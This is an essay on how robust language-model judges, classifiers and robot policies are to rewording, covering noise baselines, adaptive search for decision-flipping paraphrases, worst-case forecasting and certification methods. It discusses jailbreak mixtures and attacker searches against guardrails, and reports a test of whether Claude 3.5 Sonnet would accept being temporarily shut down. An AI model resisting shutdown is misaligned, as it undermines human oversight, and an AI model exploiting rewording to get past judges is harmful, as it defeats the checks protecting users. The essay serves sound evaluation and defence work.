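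Li and colleagues measured their noise level partly by accident, when a programming error made them run the original condition twice. Overall success differed between identical runs by 2.0 points for OpenVLA and 0.8 for a stronger model, OpenVLA-OFT. Individual episodes varied more, and two runs of OpenVLA-OFT from the same 500 starting positions had different outcomes for 4% of them. This noise is trivial next to a loss of 38 points but would matter for an equivalence claim with a margin of 2 or 3, particularly since the published intervals exclude variation between complete runs. On another set of tasks, two baseline runs of OpenVLA differed by 5.0 points.

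The study also has an unusually good positive control, which gave the robot the instruction for a different task without changing the scene or the definition of success. On tasks that involved fetching an object, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the correct one 96% of the time when told the wrong name, because it could infer the task from the scene. It would have passed a rewording test on those tasks without reading the instruction. On tasks where only the instruction identified the goal, it never succeeded with a wrong instruction, and a paraphrase lowered its success rate by 10.4 points.

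Li and colleagues then trained both models further with paraphrased instructions. On the paraphrases that had lowered OpenVLA's success by 38.0 points, the retrained model scored 2.0 points higher than on the original instructions, with an interval from −4.0 to +8.0. The one-sided bound on the loss is about 3 points for these paraphrases and about 2.4 points for phrasings withheld from training. OpenVLA still lost 32.0 points when its extra training used only the original instructions.

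The interval for OpenVLA-OFT is narrower on the tasks that require the instruction. Its difference after training was 0.0 points, with a 90% interval from about −2.0 to +1.7. This would pass TOST with a 3-point margin, provided that variation between complete runs did not widen the interval too much. The retrained models still failed when given the wrong instruction, so they had not become consistent by ignoring the instructions. The equivalence would apply to the overall success rate, not to individual episodes. Further training also lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions by 3.2 points.

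### Whether rigid scoring explains the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues dispute much of the earlier evidence for sensitivity to wording. According to the summary in *JudgeSense*, they argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A program that checks for an exact match with "Paris" may mark "The capital is Paris" as wrong, so a rewording that only makes the model answer in a full sentence appears to lower its accuracy. Other programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option instead of checking a written answer. Hua and colleagues found that results varied less between prompts when a language model judged the answers.

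The objection is partly valid even for studies with fixed labels. Counting unreadable verdicts as flips more than triples Gemini-3-Flash's excess, and using the five-point scale more than doubles the measured effect on coherence. Anyone who saw only the larger figure in either case would overestimate how often rewording changes a judgment that matters.

But rigid scoring can't explain the rest. In the main safety study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a readable "safe" or "unsafe" every time, and equivalent rewrites still produced excess flips of about 3.5%. Llama3-8B's answers on coherence were all readable too, and its excess was 33.2 points. The robot results involve no text scoring, since the simulator checks whether the robot completed the task.

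*JudgeSense* points out, in reply to Hua and colleagues, that replacing a rigid program with a language model judge adds another decision that wording can affect. The two findings are compatible, because a judge may vary less than a crude string match and still vary too much for a particular use. Checking an answer against a known solution is probably easier than rating coherence, so the 18.1-point average should not be read as the error that Hua and colleagues' remedy would introduce. Someone who adopts that remedy can measure the judge's excess on the answers it will score.

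The last column of the table distinguishes what the researchers showed from what their published figures imply.

| Study | Decision | Edit | Noise baseline | Effect | Bound within a stated margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | Three equivalent rewrites of the policy | Three runs of the original | Pooled excess from −0.8% to 7.6% | Not tested. Intervals imply a pass at 5 points for some judges and edits, most securely for synonyms |
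| *JudgeSense* | Labels, ratings and choices between two texts | Paired instruction templates | Repeated identical prompts | Average excess from 3.4 to 18.1 points | Not tested. Intervals imply a pass at 2 points for three judges on relevance |
| Insider-trading experiment | Trade illegally or refrain | 36 rewordings of one scenario | 300 runs per wording and six batches of the original | Rates of illegal trading up to 88.7 points apart | No margin. Three models that never traded would pass at 3 points on these texts |
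| de Zarzà and colleagues | None fixed; similarity to a reference solution | Seven alterations, one of which changes the meaning | Unaltered problem, not subtracted | 50.7% to 79.6% of answers stable in the four models compared above | No |
| Li and colleagues | Success or failure of a robot's task | Paraphrased instruction | Repeated baseline runs, 0.8 to 2.0 points apart | Loss of 38.0 points for OpenVLA before retraining | No margin. After retraining, intervals imply a loss of at most about 3 points |

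## What a bound from sampled rewordings says about a searched one

The studies above took their rewordings from a generator or a fixed list and did not select them for changing a decision. Weng and colleagues say so explicitly, contrasting their rewrites with studies that search for worst-case inputs. In practice, people may have a reason to search. For example, an applicant can rephrase a letter until an automated screener accepts it. An equivalence test bounds the average flip rate over a generator's edits, but a search succeeds if it finds a single edit that flips the decision.

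The distinction between sampled and searched changes is older than today's language models. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measures a classifier's adversarial robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes its label, averaged over inputs, and defines robustness to random noise separately. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes a standard between the two, under which a classifier must be correct on most perturbations of an input, but not necessarily all.

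### Two models with the same average

Suppose two deterministic models each have an average flip rate of 1%. In the concentrated model, 1% of items flip under every rewording and the other 99% never flip. In the diffuse model, every item flips under 1% of its possible rewordings. The table gives the share of items on which a search finds a flip by trying random rewordings one after another.

| Rewordings tried per item | Concentrated model | Diffuse model |
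|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 1% | 47.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 95.1% |
| 512 | 1% | 99.4% |

A test that uses one rewording per item cannot distinguish these models. In both, a random rewording of a random item has a 1% chance of flipping the decision, so 1,000 items produce about ten flips with the same sampling error.

Testing a second rewording of each item would distinguish the concentrated model from the diffuse one. In the concentrated model, about ten of the 1,000 items would flip both times and none would flip only once. In the diffuse model, about 20 would flip once, and an item would flip twice in only one study in ten. Using one rewording per item bounds the average most efficiently, so a tester worried about searches has to accept a less efficient design.

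### Why 300 clean trials do not rule out a successful search

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a flip give an upper bound of 1% on the flip rate. But if 1% of an item's rewordings flip the decision, 300 independent random tries have a 95% chance of finding one that does. So a search no longer than the test could still be very likely to find a flip, even if the bound holds.

A search can find a flip even when the true rate is below the bound. If every item flips under 0.23% of its rewordings, a test of 300 pairs finds no flips half the time, and a search of 300 rewordings of one item finds at least one flip half the time. It would therefore not be surprising for a search to find a flip after a test had found none.

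To show that 300 random tries would break no more than 5% of items, a tester has to establish that the average flip rate is below about 0.017%, which takes about 17,500 trials without a flip.

### What an average bound does imply

An upper bound d on the average flip rate still limits the effect of some ways of choosing a rewording. The table uses d = 1% and again assumes a model that always makes the same decision on identical text. Each limit holds with the same confidence as the bound.

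| Limit | Example | No information when |
|---|---|---|
| At most d/t of items have a flip probability of t or more | At most 2% of items flip under half or more of their rewordings | t is 1% or less |
| k random tries per item break at most a share kd of items | Ten tries break at most 10% | k is 100 or more |
| A chooser who uses no wording more than M times as often as the generator does gets a flip rate of at most Md | With M = 5, at most 5% | M is 100 or more |

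The limit d/t follows from how an average works. If more than 2% of items flipped at least half the time, those items alone would push the average above 1%. This is reassuring if the wording is chosen at random, but we can infer little from it about whether a search would find a rewording that flips the decision. An item that flips under one rewording in 10,000 counts as very stable by this measure, and a search may still find that rewording.

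The limit kd holds because the chance of at least one flip in k tries cannot exceed the sum of the chances of a flip on each try. A slightly tighter limit is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ, which the diffuse model reaches. Among models with the same average, the diffuse model is therefore the most vulnerable to random search.

The limit Md is useful when ordinary users write differently from the generator. Suppose formal rewordings make up 10% of the generator's output and 50% of what users write, and the two are otherwise alike. Then no wording is more than five times as common among users as in the generator's output, so M is 5. This factor has to hold for each item separately, because a user may choose the wording to suit the case.

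The same limit covers someone who draws k random rewordings and submits one of them. No rule for picking it can make any wording more than k times as likely, so M is at most k. An adaptive search, by contrast, uses the result of each try to choose the next one, and may settle on a wording that the generator writes once in 10,000 outputs. M is then 10,000, and the limit is 10,000%.

If the generator never produces a wording, no finite M applies. For example, a test on formal paraphrases gives no bound for a rewording in dialect. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution of perturbations is unknown, but only certified methods can show that no rewording in a defined set changes the decision.

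### How flips are spread in practice

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice among ordinary paraphrases matters. It tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each with several checked paraphrases. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Correct on every wording | Correct on at least one |
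|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave a wrong or missing answer 26.3% of the time, averaged across wordings. Picking the worst wording of each question would raise that to 41.5%, and picking the best would lower it to 14.3%. Average accuracy was only 2.6 points below accuracy on the original wording, so it would be hard to predict this range from the average.

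GPT-4.1 is much closer to the concentrated extreme than to the diffuse one. If wording never mattered, it would answer 73.7% of questions correctly on every wording. If each answer had an independent 73.7% chance of being correct, it would get only about 9% of questions right on all of eight wordings, which is roughly how many wordings Faghih and colleagues used on GSM8K. The measured figure is 58.5%, so most of GPT-4.1's errors on TruthfulQA come from particular questions that it tends to get wrong however they are worded, but enough errors depend on wording to make a search worthwhile.

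Faulty paraphrases may account for part of that remainder. On TruthfulQA, human annotators agreed with the automatic meaning check on 98% of pairs. If the other 2% were faulty and fell at random, about 15% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase among eight. Faulty paraphrases that add at most 2 points to an average could therefore add as many as 15 points to a worst-of-eight score. On GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues required a second model to approve each paraphrase, and the gap between the best and worst wordings remained substantial. Their GSM8K figures are otherwise hard to use because two tables give different rates at which GPT-4.1 was correct on every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%.

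*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found very uneven flip rates in guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Across six models, paraphrases flipped 0.06% to 0.80% of labels on texts the model had confidently called safe, 24% to 83% on texts with intermediate scores, and 36% to 75% on texts it had confidently called unsafe. Some of these groups may have been tiny, since five flips in six texts would give the published rate of 83.33%.

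The average flip rate can be low even when a group of fragile texts has a high one, so a tester who can identify those texts in advance should bound their flip rate separately.

### Random and adaptive search over checked rewrites

Picking the worst of eight paraphrases is a very short search. Yang and Wang (2026) compared longer searches in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*. They studied two released models that predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper. Each model scores papers from 0 to 100, based on the probabilities of "accept" and "reject".

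A language model wrote up to 24 paragraph rewrites for each paper, with instructions to preserve every fact and the strength of every claim. A program checked that numbers, equations and citations were unchanged, and a second language model checked the meaning. For 128 papers, Yang and Wang then searched for the best combination of up to eight approved rewrites. A random search sampled combinations and kept the best. An adaptive search repeatedly added the rewrite that improved the score most, stopping when none improved it.

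Both searches scored wordings with a surrogate, a simple classifier based on word frequencies and features such as length and number of figures, rather than with the two acceptance predictors. They therefore tested whether wordings chosen with one scorer also raise the scores of another. Yang and Wang recorded the choices after at most 1, 8, 64 and 512 surrogate evaluations. At 64 and 512, the model that had checked the meaning of the rewrites also checked the whole edited paper, and a paper that failed counted as no gain. The choices at 1 and 8 were not checked this way, so Yang and Wang treat those results as exploratory.

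With 512 evaluations, the adaptive search raised the surrogate's score by about 1.0 point and the random search raised it by about 0.8. On the two acceptance predictors, the difference between the searches was 0.05 and −0.01 points, with 95% intervals extending about half a point either way. The two searches are therefore equivalent in their effect on the predictors at a margin of 1 point. Neither search detectably raised the predictors' scores above those of the unedited papers.

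This is weak evidence that the predictors would withstand a direct search. When Yang and Wang used each predictor's own scores to choose among five rewrites, the chosen rewrite scored 1.8 points higher than a random choice for one predictor and 1.3 points higher for the other. Rewrites chosen with the surrogate did no better than random ones. The advantage from using the predictor's own scores was small but clear, and it grew with more candidates. A gain of 1.8 points would change a decision only for papers already close to the cut-off.

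One of the researchers also judged 59 of the edited papers without seeing their scores and found no change of meaning, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of invalid results. This is reassuring about these searches, but a search that raises scores more might do so by selecting rewrites whose changes of meaning the checker missed. The same researcher separately reviewed 30 rewrites that the main checker had accepted and a second checker had rejected, and judged 13 of them invalid.

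A failed search is evidence only about searches of similar strength. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a search engine's document-scoring model before and after training meant to make it more robust. The training seemed to reduce successful manipulations much more when the search budget was small than when it was larger. The larger search kept twice as many candidates, tried twice as many variants of each and ran for up to four times as many steps, so it could examine up to 16 times as many texts. A report of a failed search should therefore state the budget, the method and whether the searcher could see scores or only decisions.

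### Forecasting the worst of many wordings

Testers can sometimes predict how bad the worst wording in a large sample will be without testing every wording. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

One forecasting method measures, for each sampled input, the probability that the model will behave in an unwanted way, and then tracks how the highest probabilities grow with the number of inputs. If p is the probability exceeded by one input in n, the method assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one wording in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 5%. Then −log p has shrunk to 65% of its previous value. Repeating that step predicts a probability of about 14% for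 the worst wording in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that gives a model its role. They used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to predict the highest probability of the unwanted answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases where a tester most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the small sample had made the unwanted answer the more likely one.

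Forecasts of much rarer outputs were less accurate. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual inputs can change the forecast a lot.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related calculation for the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds a chosen level of risk. If F is the share of inputs at or below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. If one wording in 1,000 is risky, a sample of 1,000 contains at least one risky wording about 63% of the time.

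For rewording, this approach needs more than a list of flips. If a model always gives the same decision for the same wording and the tester sees only the label, each wording's flip probability is 0 or 1, so a sample with no flips contains no trend to extrapolate. The tester therefore needs the probabilities behind the labels. A classifier whose probability for the other label reaches 45% under some wordings is closer to flipping than one whose probability never exceeds 5%, even if neither has flipped yet.

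The forecasts also assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt their inputs to the model, a case their experiments did not cover. A forecast for the worst of 100,000 random rewordings therefore does not limit what an adaptive search can find. Jones and colleagues add that direct searches can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use. Such searches can also miss failures by looking in the wrong place.

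### Rerunning a flip that a search has found

When a model's decisions vary from run to run, a search can also pick out rewordings that changed the result only by chance. Suppose a grader passes an essay 95% of the time under every wording, so rewording has no effect. A tester who submits 20 rewordings once each has a 64% chance of seeing at least one "fail", and with 100 rewordings a "fail" is almost certain. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the rewording caused it.

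Such accidents could be common. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted identical prompts five times to each of five judge models at near-zero temperature, and the judgments matched 89.8% of the time. If that figure is the share of items on which all five runs agreed, a search would find an apparent flip on about one item in ten without changing a word.

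At a temperature near zero, agreement averaged 0.40 across reworded prompts and 0.89 across identical ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This supports Subasic and colleagues' conclusion that wording matters on average, but it does not show that wording caused any particular flip. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement across identical prompts was only 0.39, about the same as across reworded prompts near zero. Some of the rewordings also changed the question slightly. In one pair, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", but a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

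Noise can mislead a search even when it is as low as the 4% disagreement that Li and colleagues found between identical robot runs. A tester who ran each episode ten more times and looked for any outcome that differed from the first would find a difference in about 8% to 21% of episodes. The lower figure applies if the noise comes from a few episodes that could go either way, and the higher one if it is spread evenly across all episodes.

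The tester should therefore resubmit both the original and the wording that the search found, several times each and in mixed order, and ignore the run that got the wording selected. If the essay grader has to return "fail" in at least three of five new runs, a rewording with no effect passes this check only about 0.1% of the time. If a search puts 1,000 candidates through the check, about one would still be expected to pass by chance, so the final candidate needs another set of fresh runs. People should also confirm that it preserves the meaning, because a search favors edits that change the meaning as well as lucky runs.

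Rerunning a model may not expose rounding errors, because they can recur exactly on the same hardware and software. In their planned analysis, Yang and Wang ran the acceptance predictors at low numerical precision, and rounding caused most of the changes in score after a rewrite. They discovered this by rescoring the papers at higher precision. A gain caused by rounding is real for anyone whose paper the low-precision system scores, but it may disappear when the operator changes the software.

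The limits on averages also apply to noisy models if the tester uses the excess flip rate and measures noise under both wordings, because the true excess is then never negative. With two labels, a rewording that shifts the chance of a decision by 50 points has an excess of 25 points. A bound of 1 point on the average excess therefore limits shifts that large to at most 4% of pairs of items and rewordings. The bound does not limit how often a search will find a different decision, since noise alone can produce one. If applicants may resubmit as often as they like, the operator also has to consider how often an unchanged application would eventually succeed.

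## Methods that bound the worst rewording

Some methods bound the worst case rather than the average flip rate, but only within an exactly defined set of edits. The guarantee is usually stronger and takes less compute to obtain when that set is narrow.

### Removing the variation

Spacing cannot change a decision if software first normalizes the text by replacing every run of spaces with a single space. An applicant who tries a thousand spacing variants of a letter is then resubmitting the same letter, and any differences between the decisions are run-to-run noise. The operator can remove this noise by storing the first decision for each normalized text and reusing it for every resubmission, although this also preserves any mistake in that decision.

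This guarantee holds for any model and takes almost no computation. It is useful because spacing affects a language model more than it affects a reader. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that adding one space can change a text's tokens considerably.

Normalizing destroys meaning when the layout carries information. In Python, indentation determines which commands depend on a condition. A refund command indented under "if approved" pays only approved customers, while the same command moved to the left margin may pay everyone. A model that received both programs without their indentation could not tell them apart. Similarly, if a table row shows 12 for January, a blank for February and 15 for March, collapsing the spaces makes the 15 look like February's figure.

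The operator can exempt code and tables from normalization, but spacing can then still affect decisions about them. An applicant might also format an ordinary letter as code to avoid it.

Software could treat synonyms the same way, by replacing every word in a group with one standard word. But it is often unclear which words belong in a group. "Permit" is close to "allow" and "allow" is close to "tolerate", yet a manager who tolerates late reports has not permitted them. Asking a language model to rewrite every text in a standard style gives no guarantee either, since the model's output may depend on the original wording.

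### Testing every version

If the possible edits form a short list, the tester can try them all. For example, a company with five approved wordings of a policy can submit each record under all five. If the model always makes the same decision on identical text, this shows which of those records flip, with no sampling error. The tester has to run a noisy model repeatedly on every version, which reintroduces sampling error.

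Testing every version soon becomes impossible when edits are combined. If ten words in a text each have five options, counting the original word, there are 5¹⁰ or 9,765,625 versions. At ten submissions a second, testing one item would take more than 11 days. Allowing at most two changed words leaves only 761 versions, and allowing three leaves 8,441, but someone searching for a rewording that changes the decision has no reason to respect the limit. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated that a typical film review in their data had 10³¹ versions.

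These methods cover every version of a text without running the model on each one. In a simplified case, a model adds up a score for each word and accepts the text if the total is above zero. Suppose the total is 4 and each of the ten words has four alternatives, the worst of which lowers the total by 0.3. The tester only has to look up the scores of those 40 alternatives to show that no combination can lower the total by more than 3, so the model accepts all 9.8 million versions.

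Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. It works through the network layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer to calculate the lowest and highest value that each number in the next could take. The ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation combines extreme values that no actual text would produce together. A text that passes is certified to keep the same decision under every allowed rewording, but the wide ranges can also make a safe text fail.

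Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers to keep the ranges narrow. On film reviews, these classifiers were right 75% of the time when an adversary chose the substitutions, compared with 8% for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to character changes as well as synonyms.

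Those classifiers were tiny by today's standards. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that such methods do not scale to current language models. They lose too much precision and need the model's internal parameters, which companies rarely release for their leading models.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing does not require access to a model's internals. It was first used on images, where the software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each, and returns the most common label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends only on the size of the majority and how far the input can change. For text, the software can hide random words instead of adding noise.

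Suppose an automated screener makes many copies of a 50-word letter, each showing five randomly chosen words and hiding the other 45. The model votes "accept" or "reject" on each copy, and the screener follows the majority. Now an applicant replaces d of the words. Any copy that hides all the replaced words is the same as before, so the replacements can't affect its vote. For a text of n words with s left visible, the share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

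Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. In the worst case, all of those copies voted with the majority before the change and against it afterwards. The majority's share therefore falls by at most Δ. If p is its share before the change and there are two labels, the decision stands as long as p − Δ is above 50%.

Suppose the model returns "reject" for 900 of 1,000 random copies. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of "reject" among all possible copies is about 88.3%. Subtracting Δ gives the smallest share that "reject" could have after the change.

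| Words replaced | Copies affected (Δ) | Lowest possible share for "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 42.3% | 46.0% |

With 95% confidence, no replacement of up to four words can turn the majority to "accept", whichever words and positions the applicant chooses. A single vote can still go the other way. If the true majority were only 53%, a fresh vote with 1,000 copies would do so about 3% of the time.

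The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single reading of the whole letter, so the operator has to use the vote for every real decision. At 1,000 copies per action, a company that reviews 10,000 agent actions a month would need 10 million model runs a month. Image classifiers can need even more copies. *RRISE* (2026) cites a study that used up to 100,000 copies per image and needed over 1,500 hours of GPU time to certify 50,000 images.

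Hiding words also makes the decision harder. A single replaced word appears in s/n of the copies, and with two labels that share must be below p − 50%. Because p cannot exceed 100%, the copies must hide more than half the text to certify the decision against even one replaced word. A model given five words out of 50 may pick up the topic or tone but can hardly apply a rule with an exception. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing works with any model in theory but in practice needs one trained to tolerate noise.

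The certificate also covers replacements that should change the decision, such as "now" for "not" in a rule about what an agent may share. If a judge's vote on a case is certified against any one-word change to the policy, the vote stays the same after this change too, so a judge that correctly changed its vote could not be certified on that case.

Many harmless edits fall outside the certificate. The method compares texts position by position, so adding "please" at the start shifts every later word and counts as changing almost the whole text. Switching from active to passive voice has the same effect.

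### Certified language models in 2025

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies of each input. It certified decisions against changes to an average of 1.58 words in sentences from film reviews, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in school mathematics problems. Chen, Wei and colleagues certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, which may amount to a single word. They certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41 replaced tokens, but only for changes within a set region at the end of the prompt.

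The figures in *CluCERT* may be too high. Wang and colleagues fill the hidden positions with synonyms instead of leaving them blank, which keeps the copies readable. Their proof assumes that two copies are identical whenever the changed words are hidden. But if the software looks up synonyms for the hidden word, an original word and its replacement can produce different substitutes, which makes the copies differ.

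They also multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how often a visible change alters the vote. The proof defines γ as a worst case, but in practice they set it to roughly the majority's share. In the letter example, this would raise the certificate from four words to five. They justify the shortcut in the appendix by assuming that copies showing a changed word vote much like the others. This assumption is least plausible for the words that matter most, which are the ones someone trying to flip the decision would change.

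Another gap is that the software shortens each text to its most important words, and the certificate covers changes only to the shortened text. One change to the original could alter several of the words kept, which might exceed the certified number of changes.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters characters in a prompt to disable text added by an attacker. The defense's certificate depends on ε, the largest chance that an attack still works after a given number of its characters have changed. The paper proposes estimating ε from validation data. The estimate may be reasonable for known attacks, but the certificate would not cover a new kind of attack that survived more often.

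### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, cover a much wider range of inputs because they do not bound the worst case. They take prompts that differ only in a person's demographic group and put the same random text in front of each. This text is made of random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), or slightly altered versions of a jailbreak's internal representation. A program then checks the model's responses for bias.

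Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues repeat this with 50 random additions and use the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the probability of an unbiased result. If none of the 50 shows bias, the two-sided 95% interval is 93% to 100%. For GPT-4 with mixtures of jailbreaks, the lower and upper bounds on one dataset averaged 80% and 96%. Like the bounds from an equivalence test, these apply to a probability, so they don't limit what a search could find. The team accepts this, arguing that some prompts will always produce bias, so certification should measure how often it happens.

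The certificate also depends on the program that detects bias, which agreed with human judgments in 76% of cases on that dataset. Errors in the program could therefore easily matter more than the sampling error.

*Lumos* is a programming language for defining such distributions and drawing independent prompts from them. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues found that the model Qwen-VL gave safe driving advice for right turns in the rain at most 10% of the time. They describe statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments. This may be true for open-ended prompts, but normalization gives a stronger guarantee for changes in spacing.

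A certificate of this kind can account for a developer trying several instructions and keeping the best. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), a developer compares N instructions for a judge that blocks attacks, looking for one that misses few. Computing each bound at an error rate of 5%/N keeps the total risk of a false bound at most 5%, even if the developer picks the best result. With 20 instructions and no misses in 300 attacks, this correction raises the bound on the miss rate from 1.0% to 2.0%. It works because the developer chooses from a fixed list and the attacks are a random sample. It does not protect against an attacker who keeps rewording an attack until the judge misses it.

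### Why free paraphrase has no certificate

A proof about every paraphrase of a text needs a definition of the set of paraphrases. A rule can define all spacing variants, and a word list can define all permitted substitutions, but there is no agreed formal definition of all sentences with the same meaning as the original.

Ambiguous sentences pose one difficulty. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which checks translations of sentences into logic, accepts a translation if it matches at least one admissible reading. Consider the rule "Agents may not contact customers and suppliers who have complained." It may forbid contact with all customers, or only with those who have complained. Two paraphrases could each faithfully express a different reading, and a judge could then correctly give different decisions about a customer who has never complained.

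The problem remains even in formal mathematics, where any two proven theorems are logically equivalent because both are true, but may be about entirely different things. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore restricts the steps that a proof of equivalence may use. Its best method recognized 330 of 407 equivalent pairs of mathematical statements and accepted no pair that wasn't equivalent. The paper still describes acceptance as evidence, not proof, that a reformulation is faithful.

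In *FormInv* (2026), which contains 760 items based on 103 theorems, freer rewordings needed more human checking. For surface rewordings, software verified the algebra where it could, and people audited a fifth of the items. For rewordings that replaced a term with its definition, an expert had to check every one.

For ordinary language, researchers use substitutes for a definition of harmless rewording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) requires two language models to agree that a paraphrase asks the same question, and a third to find that each version implies the other. Faghih and colleagues' findings held up under stricter filters, but each filter accepts a different set of paraphrases. Weng and colleagues had people confirm that the meaning was unchanged, but their released tool can run with only the automatic filter, which does not check meaning.

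A proof that covered every text accepted by such a filter would apply only to those texts. The filter may reject real paraphrases, including the one that flips the decision, and it may accept texts with a different meaning, so a good judge could fail. Wang and colleagues illustrate a harmful synonym swap by changing an airline's "thoughtful" response to delayed flights into a "polite" one. But a polite response may not have helped the passengers, so a model that rated the second sentence less positively would not clearly be wrong.

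### What a failed search leaves open

When no certificate covers free paraphrase, testers often search for a paraphrase that changes the model's decision. Finding one proves that the decision on that text is not robust to paraphrase. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) explains that a successful substitution sets an upper limit on the number of word changes a model can withstand. A certificate sets a lower limit, so if a search flips a decision by replacing six words and a certificate covers any four, the most changes the model can withstand is four or five.

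If a search finds no rewording that flips the decision, it sets no upper limit on the smallest change needed to flip it, and without a certificate there is no lower limit either. Changing a single word might flip the decision if the search never tried that change. A failed search amounts to a certificate only if it covered every version in a defined set and the model always makes the same decision on the same text.

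Randomness can make a failed search especially misleading. Chen, Wei and colleagues ran a strong automated search against safety detectors that randomly altered their inputs. The search could add 20 tokens, which they considered enough to change a request's meaning from harmful to safe, so they expected the detectors to fail often. The detectors still appeared to withstand the search more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that the random alterations had obstructed the search and that it had probably missed many successful inputs.
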